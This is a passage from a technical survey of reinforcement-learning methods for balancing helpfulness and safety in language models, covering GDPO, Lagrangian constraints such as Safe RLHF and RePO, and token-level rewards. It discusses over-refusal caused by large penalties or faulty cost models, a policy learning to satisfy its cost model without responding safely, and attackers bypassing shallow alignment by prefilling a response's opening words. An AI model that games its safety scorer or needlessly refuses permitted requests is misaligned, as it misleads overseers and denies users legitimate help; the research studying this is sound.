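GDPO usually did better than GRPO, but not in every setting, contrary to the paper's claim. GRPO was slightly more accurate on several other mathematics tests, and when the code reward also penalised bugs, the two methods passed about the same number of tests. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards in *CorrGRPO* and found a smaller difference. The two methods' average scores were within 0.2 points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest,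 7B.

In the tool-use task, GRPO without division by the standard deviation never learned the output format and scored 0% on it. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness may have outweighed format. Summing rewards could cause the same failure with RLOO, which is nearly the same rule. Putting the scores on similar ranges should make this less likely.

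The mathematics runs also show that changing the weights can have little effect when one goal is easier than the other. Keeping a response short is easier than solving the problem, and both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while accuracy fell. Halving the weight on length changed little. Liu and colleagues got better results with a *gate*, which gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, the gate raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

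A safety developer could use the same method to count helpfulness only when a response is safe enough. In the car example, with a threshold of 0.9, the sums become 0, 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6, and the RLOO advantages are −1.13, 0.47, 1.00 and −0.33. The gate discourages D's risky details, but it reinforces the bare refusal again, because a safe response keeps its full safety score even if it is useless.

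Hu and colleagues tested summed rewards on a security problem. They trained agents to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools, a threat called *prompt injection*. The agent earned 1 for finishing the task and 1 if the attack failed. They compared GRPO with their own method, CorrGRPO, which keeps the summed reward but divides it by a number based on the correlations between the rewards. This prevents the reward with the largest spread from setting the size of the update. It changes how much each prompt counts, but not which of its responses the update favours. On two benchmarks that were not part of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had these results, in percent:

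| Training | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 47.0 | 36.2 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 41.8 | 13.5 |
| CorrGRPO | 59.8 | 53.3 | 6.2 |

GRPO made this agent more secure but much less useful, even though half the reward was for usefulness. The loss of usefulness did not occur in the other two models, so it may be the result of one bad run. Hu and colleagues did not include GDPO in the security experiment.

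Chen and colleagues ran the most direct safety test of GDPO. On Qwen3-8B, the average safety error was 16.1% with GDPO and 15.5% with GRPO. The model trained with GDPO gave harmful responses slightly more often on all three harmfulness benchmarks and refused needlessly slightly less often. The differences are small, and Chen and colleagues don't specify which rewards they normalised separately, so the result shows no benefit from GDPO but doesn't rule one out.

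Other safety projects have used GDPO without testing it against GRPO on the same rewards. *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models to notice and correct unsafe steps partway through a response. The model receives a reward of 1 for a harmless final answer. Reflecting on its own output first adds a bonus if the final answer is harmless and subtracts the same amount if it is harmful. The trained model resisted over 90% of indirect jailbreaks, which hide the harmful request inside a puzzle or a longer task, though supervised training on examples of reflection may explain much of that success. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses GDPO to train a safety judge, with separate rewards for identifying the source of a risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm.

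GDPO also doesn't solve the hardest part of safety training, when every response to a prompt has the same unsafe score. The normalised safety reward is then zero, but the separately normalised helpfulness reward still has its full effect, so GDPO reinforces the most helpful of the harmful answers. With helpfulness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the advantages before batch normalisation are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Multiplying helpfulness by safety before normalising avoids this when the safety scores are zero.

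## Treating safety as a constraint

A developer can set a limit on harm instead of choosing a fixed weight for safety. Constrained training then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below that limit, and adjusts the weight on safety as it runs.

### From a limit to a multiplier

The *cost* $c(x,y)$ is a score that rises with harmfulness. It usually comes from a *cost model*, which developers train separately from the helpfulness reward. With $h$ for the helpfulness score and $\tau$ for the limit, the problem is

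$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where the averages run over the training prompts and the policy's own responses.

A policy gradient can raise an average reward, but it can't handle a side condition directly. The *Lagrangian* turns the condition into a charge, at a price $\lambda \ge 0$ called the *multiplier*:

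$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[h] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau\big)$$

Training maximises $L$ over the policy's weights while minimising it over $\lambda$. If the average cost exceeds the limit, a larger $\lambda$ always lowers $L$, so a policy that breaks the limit can't be the solution. If the average cost is below the limit, the minimising value of $\lambda$ is zero, and only helpfulness and the KL penalty affect $L$.

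For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\tau$ does not depend on the weights. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\big[(h - \lambda c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with $h - \lambda c$ as the reward, so every rule in the REINFORCE family can use it. The slope of $L$ in $\lambda$ is $\tau - \mathbb{E}[c]$, and a step downhill gives the multiplier update

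$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar{c} - \tau)\big)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cost in the latest batch and $\eta$ is a step size. With a limit of 0.1, an average cost of 0.35 and a step size of 1, $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1.25. It keeps rising until the average cost falls below the limit, then starts to fall. Because it accumulates past violations, it can still be too high at that point, which makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires until $\lambda$ comes down.

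Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) work out the theory for steering a frozen model in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, and the same mathematics applies to training. The average cost of the best policy for a given $\lambda$ never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so finding the right multiplier is a one-dimensional search. They also show that, as long as some policy stays strictly below the limit, solving the constrained problem is equivalent to finding the best $\lambda$. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight would lead to the same policy, and the benefit of adjusting the multiplier is that the developer doesn't have to know that weight in advance.

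### The multiplier in the car example

For the four responses to the question about car thieves, let the cost be $c = 1 - s$. The reward becomes $h - \lambda(1 - s) = h + \lambda s - \lambda$. The last term is the same for every response, so subtracting a baseline removes it, and what remains is a weighted sum with $\lambda$ as the weight on safety. The RLOO advantages for four values of $\lambda$ are:

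| Response | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer with working instructions | 0.37 | −0.50 | −1.37 | −3.10 |
| B: bare refusal | −0.57 | −0.10 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| C: refusal with useful alternatives | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| D: partial answer with a few risky details | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

A fixed multiplier of 1 gives the same advantages as adding the two scores with equal weights. The constraint makes a difference only because $\lambda$ changes during training. These four responses have an average cost of 0.35, so if the whole batch had the same average and the limit were 0.1, $\lambda$ would rise from 1. Above about 1.2, the update starts to reinforce the bare refusal, and above 3.5 it starts to discourage D's risky details. Once the average cost is below 0.1, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness gets more relative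 weight.

All prompts share one multiplier, which can cause over-refusal. Good answers to a harmless prompt should have a cost near zero, so a high $\lambda$ should barely affect them. But if the cost model wrongly assigns a cost of 0.2 to a useful answer, the error subtracts 0.2 from the reward when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.8 when $\lambda$ is 4.

### Safe RLHF and its cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models, using PPO. Annotators first labelled each response safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it was harmless in all 14 categories. They then compared responses to the same prompt on helpfulness and, separately, on harmlessness. Useful instructions for becoming a serial killer could therefore be preferred for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

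Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. PPO trained on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

A limit on cost requires a score with a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training does not provide. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safety labels to the loss. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, with a label $\ell$ of $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for safe, the loss is

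$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_w) - c(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\ell_w\, c(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\ell_l\, c(y_l)\big)$$

The first term of the loss ranks the two responses by cost. The other two push the cost of a harmful response above zero and the cost of a safe one below it. If a harmful response has a cost of 1.5 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the ranking term is 0.08 and the total loss is 0.59. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged, but the total loss rises to 1.42 because the safe response now has a cost of 1.

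The multiplier update works on the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{c} - \tau)$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is a moving average of recent costs. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and an average cost 5 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ by about 5%. Safe RLHF also divides the policy's loss by $1 + \lambda$, so that a high multiplier doesn't produce huge updates like those in the last column of the car example.

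Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model with little safety training, and ran the whole process three times. In each round they collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. From the second round on, they also added prompts that researchers had used to attack the latest model. Human judges rated 53.1% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. The gaps between the two models' human preference ratings correspond to the final model winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The new data and attack prompts contributed to these gains along with the constraint.

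Safe RLHF compares its changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, which is the fairest test of the method. Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, and those of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting models worse than Safe RLHF on both measures. In theory, some fixed weight should do as well as the changing multiplier. The seven weights may have missed it, or the changing multiplier may have helped because the training runs were short and stopped well before the optimum.

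### A safety test before release

An average cost below the limit during training doesn't prove that the true average is below it. The batch may have been lucky, or the policy may have fitted its training prompts too closely. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF, which trains with RLOO and two responses per prompt. The method holds back some prompts for a final test and trains the policy on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

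$$\bar{c} + K(\delta)\,\text{sd}(c) \le \tau$$

Here $\text{sd}(c)$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $\delta$ is the chance of releasing an unsafe model that the developer will accept. The safety margin depends on the batch size $B$ and the number $n_s$ of held-out prompts:

$$K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

The $t$ values come from Student's t-distribution. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With 4,000 held-out prompts, a batch size of 64 and $\delta = 0.1$, $K$ is about 0.69. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, their average must be 3.4 below the limit.

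The standard deviation depends on the policy, so it adds a term to the gradient. Working this out gives a policy gradient with an augmented reward, where $\tilde{r}$ is the helpfulness reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\hat{R} = \tilde{r} - \lambda c - \lambda K(\delta)\,\frac{c^2 - 2\bar{c}\,c}{2\,\text{sd}(c)}$$

The paper's final formula has the mean cost in the denominator, but its derivation gives the standard deviation. Since $c^2 - 2\bar{c}c = (c - \bar{c})^2 - \bar{c}^2$ and $\bar{c}^2$ is constant, the extra penalty grows with the squared distance from the average cost. It heavily penalises unusually harmful responses, as intended, but it also penalises unusually safe ones. With $K = 0.69$, making a response even safer lowers its reward once its cost is more than about 1.45 standard deviations below the average.

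After training, the policy answers the held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its true average cost:

$$U = \bar{c} + \frac{\text{sd}(c)}{\sqrt{n_s}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}$$

HC-RLHF releases the model only if $U$ is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can use the earlier model instead. Suppose the limit is 0 and the held-out costs have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 prompts, $U$ is −0.10 and the model passes, but with only 100 prompts, $U$ is 0.45 and it fails.

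Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues prove that this procedure has at most a $\delta$ probability of releasing a model whose true average cost is over the limit, assuming the sample mean is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples. The proof covers only one test, so a developer who retrained and retested on the same held-out prompts until a model passed would lose the guarantee.

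In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%, just under the 10% maximum set by $\delta$. But every candidate passed the final safety test, so the trials don't measure how reliably that test rejects unsafe models.

A second experiment varied the limit, with one run per setting on Llama-3.2-3B. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses, with these results for HC-RLHF in percent:

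| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality on prompts from eight harm categories | 27.7 | 55.4 | 16.9 |
| Helpfulness on 100 test prompts | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Harmlessness on 100 test prompts | 46 | 25 | 29 |

The lead on harmlessness is small enough that chance might explain it.

The guarantee also covers only the average score that the cost model gives on prompts like those in the training data, which is narrower than the phrase "high-confidence safety" suggests. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, a model that constantly causes that harm can still pass. The guarantee no longer applies if users or attackers start sending different prompts, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge. Their cost model also leaves out the two label terms that Safe RLHF uses, so nothing in its training makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful, and a limit of 0 or −12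 is a point on an arbitrary scale.

### When very safe answers offset harmful ones

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on the average cost lets safe responses offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. One response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5, so the average is −2.5. The policy meets a limit of 0 although half its responses are harmful. They call this *safety compensation*. Restricting costs to between 0 and 1 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a limit of 0.1, nine responses with a cost of 0 still offset one with a cost of 1.

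Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) instead penalises each violation. It replaces the cost with $\max(c, 0)$, so a very safe response earns no credit that could offset a harmful one:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[h - \lambda \max(c, 0)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty weight grows with the average violation and never falls:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda + \alpha\,\overline{\max(c,0)},\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

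The cap on $\lambda$ is necessary because a language model gives nearly every response some probability, so the average violation never reaches exactly zero and $\lambda$ would otherwise keep growing.

Peng and colleagues use PPO and split each batch in two. Safe responses train the policy on helpfulness alone, while harmful ones also carry the penalty. In the table, the average cost and the first safe share come from the cost model that supplied the training signal, and the last column comes from GPT-4:

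| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, very low costs on safe responses offset the costs of harmful ones. The average cost is far below zero, yet the cost model rates almost a quarter of the responses as harmful. RePO lowered that share to under 9% and kept the helpfulness reward slightly above its starting value, while Safe RLHF reduced it. The Alpaca comparison used a Safe RLHF model released by that method's developers, so the two methods may not have been trained on the same data. GPT-4 judged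 28% to 31% of RePO's responses unsafe, so the policy had partly learned to score well on the cost model rather than to respond safely.

A REINFORCE version would need only the new reward, but comparing responses within a group could weaken the penalty's effect. In the car example, if the penalty is the amount by which a response's cost exceeds 0.1, A gets 0.9, D gets 0.3, and the two refusals get 0. D's penalty equals the group average, so its RLOO advantage stays at $+0.23$ however large $\lambda$ becomes.

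*RAD*, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, constrains the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, start from an idea called *first-order stochastic dominance*. Sort the costs of the trained policy and those of the starting model from lowest to highest. The trained policy dominates if its cost is no higher at any position: its best response costs no more than the starting model's best, its median no more than the median, and its worst no more than the worst. That condition is hard to train on directly, so RAD measures the total improvement and requires it to reach a minimum $\kappa$:

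$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$ in the sorted list, so $Q(0.5)$ is the median cost. A smoothed version of this measure gives a REINFORCE-style gradient, and a multiplier enforces the minimum as before.

The measure alone doesn't protect against rare disasters, because it ignores positions where the trained policy is worse. Suppose the starting model's costs are −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the trained policy's are −10, −2, 3 and 9. The improvements are 6, 2, 1 and −1. The measure counts the −1 as zero, so the average is 2.25 even though the worst response has become more harmful. RAD therefore lets the developer give more weight to the high-cost end. With all the weight on the worst quarter, this policy scores zero and fails. The developer of a medical assistant could choose this weighting, while the developer of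 a general assistant might weight the positions more evenly.

RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, and remained competitive in helpfulness. But it needs enough samples to estimate the most harmful end of the distribution, and a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses will rarely appear in a training batch.

### Fixing the penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier update altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps PPO but uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

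$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[h] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau,\, 0\big)$$

The gradient uses the reward $h - \lambda c$ while the average cost is over the limit and $h$ alone while it is under. This resembles RePO, except that the maximum here applies to the average cost rather than to the cost of each response, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

The "certifiable" part is a theorem that if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, $\lambda$ must be at least 100. The paper also allows negative rewards, but its proof then needs a penalty twice as large. The theorem is about the best possible policy, which training may not find, and Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment, not from the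 formula.

Their ablation of the penalty compared a multiplier $\lambda$ that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. With the varying multiplier, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained on the harmful side of the cost model's threshold. With $\lambda = 30$, every response to both ordinary and jailbreak prompts was on the safe side, but helpfulness fell substantially because the policy also avoided borderline responses that were safe and useful. The two settings differed in the size of the penalty as well as in whether it varied, so the comparison mostly shows that a large penalty makes a model cautious. Fixing $\lambda$ also means that the developer must again choose a weight by hand.

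CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model with a plain safe-or-harmful classifier. Pandit and colleagues trained one policy for each combination of cost model and objective, and people judged the responses to prompts from the team's own test set:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
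| CS-RLHF | moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the cost model helped more than changing the objective. The new cost model raised safety by 11.3 points with the moving multiplier and by 23.3 points with the fixed penalty. This is plausible because a constraint can only be as good as the score it limits. However, the test prompts came from the same collection as the new cost model's training data, which favours that model.

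Dai and colleagues had found the opposite. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined loss. Label quality may matter more than the form of the loss. Pandit and colleagues wrote and labelled most of their 2,500 training examples themselves, and included many safe responses that contain alarming words.

The Safe RLHF loss that Dai and colleagues print includes two label terms for every pair, so the number of label terms grows in step with the number of comparisons. Pandit and colleagues also argue that the ranking term must eventually outweigh the labels because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses, but this does not hold for the printed loss. In their example, a safe response ends up with a cost of 0.1 because annotators kept ranking it as more harmful than another safe response with a cost of −0.9.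 With the printed loss, the same response would settle at −0.45, on the safe side of zero.

Their measurements raise a more serious criticism. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, the Safe RLHF cost model rated 422 of 466 safe responses as harmful, while the CS-RLHF model, trained on the same data, misrated only 22. Such a high error rate would push a policy towards refusing nearly all borderline requests. However, these figures imply an accuracy of 58% for the Safe RLHF model, while Dai and colleagues report 85% to 96%, so the two teams may have used different versions or thresholds.

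### Constraints with GRPO

If GRPO with a multiplier computes $h - \lambda c$ before normalising, a change in $\lambda$ also changes the standard deviation used as the divisor. In the car example, the standard deviation of the combined reward is 0.27 at $\lambda = 0$ and 1.44 at $\lambda = 4$, so increasing the penalty on harm cuts the weight on helpfulness to less than a fifth of its original value. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this coupling and avoids it by normalising each score separately before applying the multiplier, much as GDPO does for ordinary sums. This made the multiplier more stable.

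With separate normalisation, however, the multiplier $\lambda$ no longer acts on the cost itself, so it no longer exactly equals the amount of reward that offsets one unit of harm. A high $\lambda$ also further amplifies any noise in the cost model that normalising has magnified.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, use separate normalisation with a different kind of constraint. Their method limits how far a model may stray from its system prompt, which can hold safety rules but also instructions about format or role. A system prompt might tell a tutoring model to reply only with guiding questions, for example, while the user demands a direct answer. A strong language model scores each response from 0 to 1 twice, once for compliance with the system prompt and once for usefulness to the user. It sees only the relevant instructions each time. The average compliance score must be at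 least 0.7, so $\lambda$ rises when compliance is below that level and falls when it is above:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{user}} + \lambda A_i^{\text{sys}}, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta(\bar{r}_{\text{sys}} - 0.7)\big)$$

Training used 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts, half of them in conflict. Each cell gives the compliance score and then the usefulness score on conflicting test prompts:

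| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Phi-3-3.8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.61 / 0.35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.38 |
| Reward for compliance only | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.21 |
| Reward for usefulness only | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.66 |
| HIPO | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.56 |

HIPO brought compliance close to the chosen level and kept much of the usefulness lost when training on the compliance reward alone. Phi-3's compliance was only 0.68 on conflicting prompts but 0.74 on the others. Because the constraint applies to average compliance, the higher score on the easier prompts could offset the lower score on the harder ones. Chen, Luo and colleagues did not compare HIPO with a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards, so their results show that the multiplier can bring compliance close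 to a target, but not that it gives a better trade-off than a well-chosen weight.

The training also carried over to safety instructions. With a safety-oriented system prompt, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful responses to 30.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts before training and 22.6% after HIPO, while over-refusal rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. Supervised fine-tuning resulted in a harmful response rate of 32.5% and an over-refusal rate of 28.1%. However, if an attacker gains control of the system prompt, a model trained with HIPO may follow malicious instructions more reliably.

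## Scoring parts of a response instead of the whole

Adding the scores, multiplying them and limiting one of them all produce a single number per response. RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ then apply that number to every token, harmful or harmless. *Credit assignment* is the task of working out which parts of a response earned the reward.

### One advantage for every token

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars, and the policy answers in three sentences. It explains that thieves look for unlocked doors, recommends a steering lock, and then gives working instructions for breaking in. The reward is 0 for a response with instructions and 1 for a response without them. The policy gives instructions 30% of the time, and the first two sentences don't change that chance. The baseline is the average reward, 0.7.

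| Sentence | Expected reward after it | Advantage, one score | Advantage, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves look for unlocked doors | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| A steering lock helps | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Working instructions | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO always behaves as described in the third column when the reward comes only at the end. If a response succeeds because of one good step, GRPO reinforces its filler too.

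The error averages out, however, because the two harmless sentences also open safe responses, which make up the other 70% and have an advantage of $+0.3$. The average advantage of these sentences is $0.3 \times (-0.7) + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0$. One score per response therefore gives the right update on average, so the credit problem is one of noise, which can still be large with eight samples per prompt.

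In the last column, each sentence gets the change in expected reward that it caused, and these changes add up to the advantage of the whole response. PPO's value model tries to estimate such changes, but the simpler rules have nothing comparable. Several recent methods add token-level information to GRPO without a value model:

- *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) adds a token reward, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the advantage that all tokens share.
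- *Grad2Reward* (2026) credits each token with the sum of the token rewards from its position to the end, then compares these sums within the group.
- Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use the gradients of a frozen reward model to decide how much each token counts. Their method beat GRPO in all four settings they tried, though a gain in general training may not carry over to safety.

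### A reward model that rewrites the response

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, replaced the reward model's score with text. Their model learns from ordinary preference pairs, with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, by minimising

$$-\log P(y_c \mid x, y_r) - \log P(y_c \mid x, y_c)$$

The first term trains the model to turn a rejected response into the chosen one, and the second trains it to leave a good response unchanged.

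During PPO, the reward model takes the policy's response as input and generates its own version. Every token before the first difference gets $+1$. From the first difference on, the reward model predicts each token from the policy's actual text so far, and the policy's token gets 0 if it matches the prediction and $-1$ if it doesn't. Suppose the policy writes "Making bombs is unsafe. If you need", while the reward model would start the second sentence with "You" and continue "If you" with "don't". Each token in the first sentence gets $+1$, "If" and "need" get $-1$ each, and "you" gets 0.

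The language feedback is a corrected answer rather than a critique, and the reward measures how closely a response matches that answer's wording, not how harmful the response is. If a safe response starts with a different word, that word gets $-1$ and no later word can get a positive reward. But the method needs no labels beyond those for an ordinary reward model.

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on safety preferences with three rewards: an ordinary scalar reward model, the new token rewards, and the same token rewards summed into one score at the end. Each cell gives GPT-4's safety win rate against the starting model, followed by a utility score from the helpfulness model that Dai and colleagues built for Safe RLHF:

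| Reward | Gemma-2B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 / −3.45 | 0.50 / −2.65 |
| Scalar reward model | 0.59 / −9.57 | 0.60 / −12.23 |
| Token rewards, summed | 0.71 / −9.16 | 0.64 / −8.22 |
| Token rewards | 0.88 / −4.14 | 0.81 / −4.03 |

The scalar reward pushed both models towards stock refusals, which reduced their utility a lot and made them only slightly safer. The token rewards made the models much safer and kept most of their utility. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of finer scoring, which accounts for more than half of the safety gain over the scalar reward in both models.

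The size of that effect is surprising because, without discounting, moving a reward from the end of a response to the tokens responsible for it leaves the average gradient unchanged. The benefit probably comes from less noise, or from making the value model's predictions easier to learn. If the value model explains the benefit, RLOO or GRPO, which don't use one, might gain a different amount. The win rates have standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24, and neither measure counts refusals of harmless prompts.

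The balance between positive and negative rewards was critical. When trained with only negative rewards, Gemma-2B produced empty responses 68.5% of the time and Llama2-7B 86% of the time, because an empty response contains no mistakes to penalize.

### Why safety training concentrates on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares safety-trained models with their untrained counterparts and finds that their output distributions differ mainly over the first few tokens. An untrained model made to start with a refusal phrase was nearly as safe as a trained one. Safety training seems to teach a model how to begin a refusal, which the model then completes using its ordinary ability to continue text. The protection often fails if an attacker can supply the opening words of the response.

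The explanations for this pattern don't all apply equally to policy gradients. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute it to the token-by-token loss that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning share. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction. But this argument doesn't involve harm, so it would apply just as well to training on any other subject.

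Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that supervised fine-tuning and DPO concentrate their updates on early tokens. The first step is that once a refusal is under way, the starting model already gives its next tokens a high probability, and a token with a probability near 1 has almost no gradient. The proof doesn't cover policy gradients, but this first step doesn't depend on the training objective. In a policy gradient, the gradient on a sampled token's logit is the advantage times $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so near-certain tokens again hardly change.

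The assumption of near-certainty did not hold in the two Llama base models that Lyu and colleagues measured. The average probability rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. The gradient there is smaller than at the start, but far from zero.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses the policy gradient itself. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. Then

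$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where each covariance is over the choice of token $t$, with the earlier tokens fixed. A token contributes only if choosing a different one would change the expected harm. If every response that opens with "I'm sorry" stays a refusal and every response that opens with "Sure" turns out harmful, the opening settles the matter and the later tokens contribute nothing. REINFORCE estimates exactly this gradient, so the argument applies to policy-gradient training. Individual updates still move the later tokens, but those movements cancel on average.

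The theorem shows that training pressure goes where the policy's own responses become harmful or safe, which need not be at the beginning. In the car example, it is the third sentence. Young's conclusion that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment is therefore stronger than the theorem supports. If the score is a safe/unsafe label, nothing after the first serious violation changes the reward, but a graded score still gives later tokens a training signal because they can make a bad response better or worse.

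*ShallowDefend* (2026) offers some support for this reading. Its model writes an assessment and a decision before it answers. The difference from the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

A learned reward model may make the concentration worse. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal separating preferred from rejected responses often lies in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such data could learn to score a response largely by its opening, and the reward would then do little to train the policy to keep the rest safe.

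Direct evidence about policy gradients is still missing. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares training methods on matched data but excludes online methods, because their changing data and rewards would confound the comparison.

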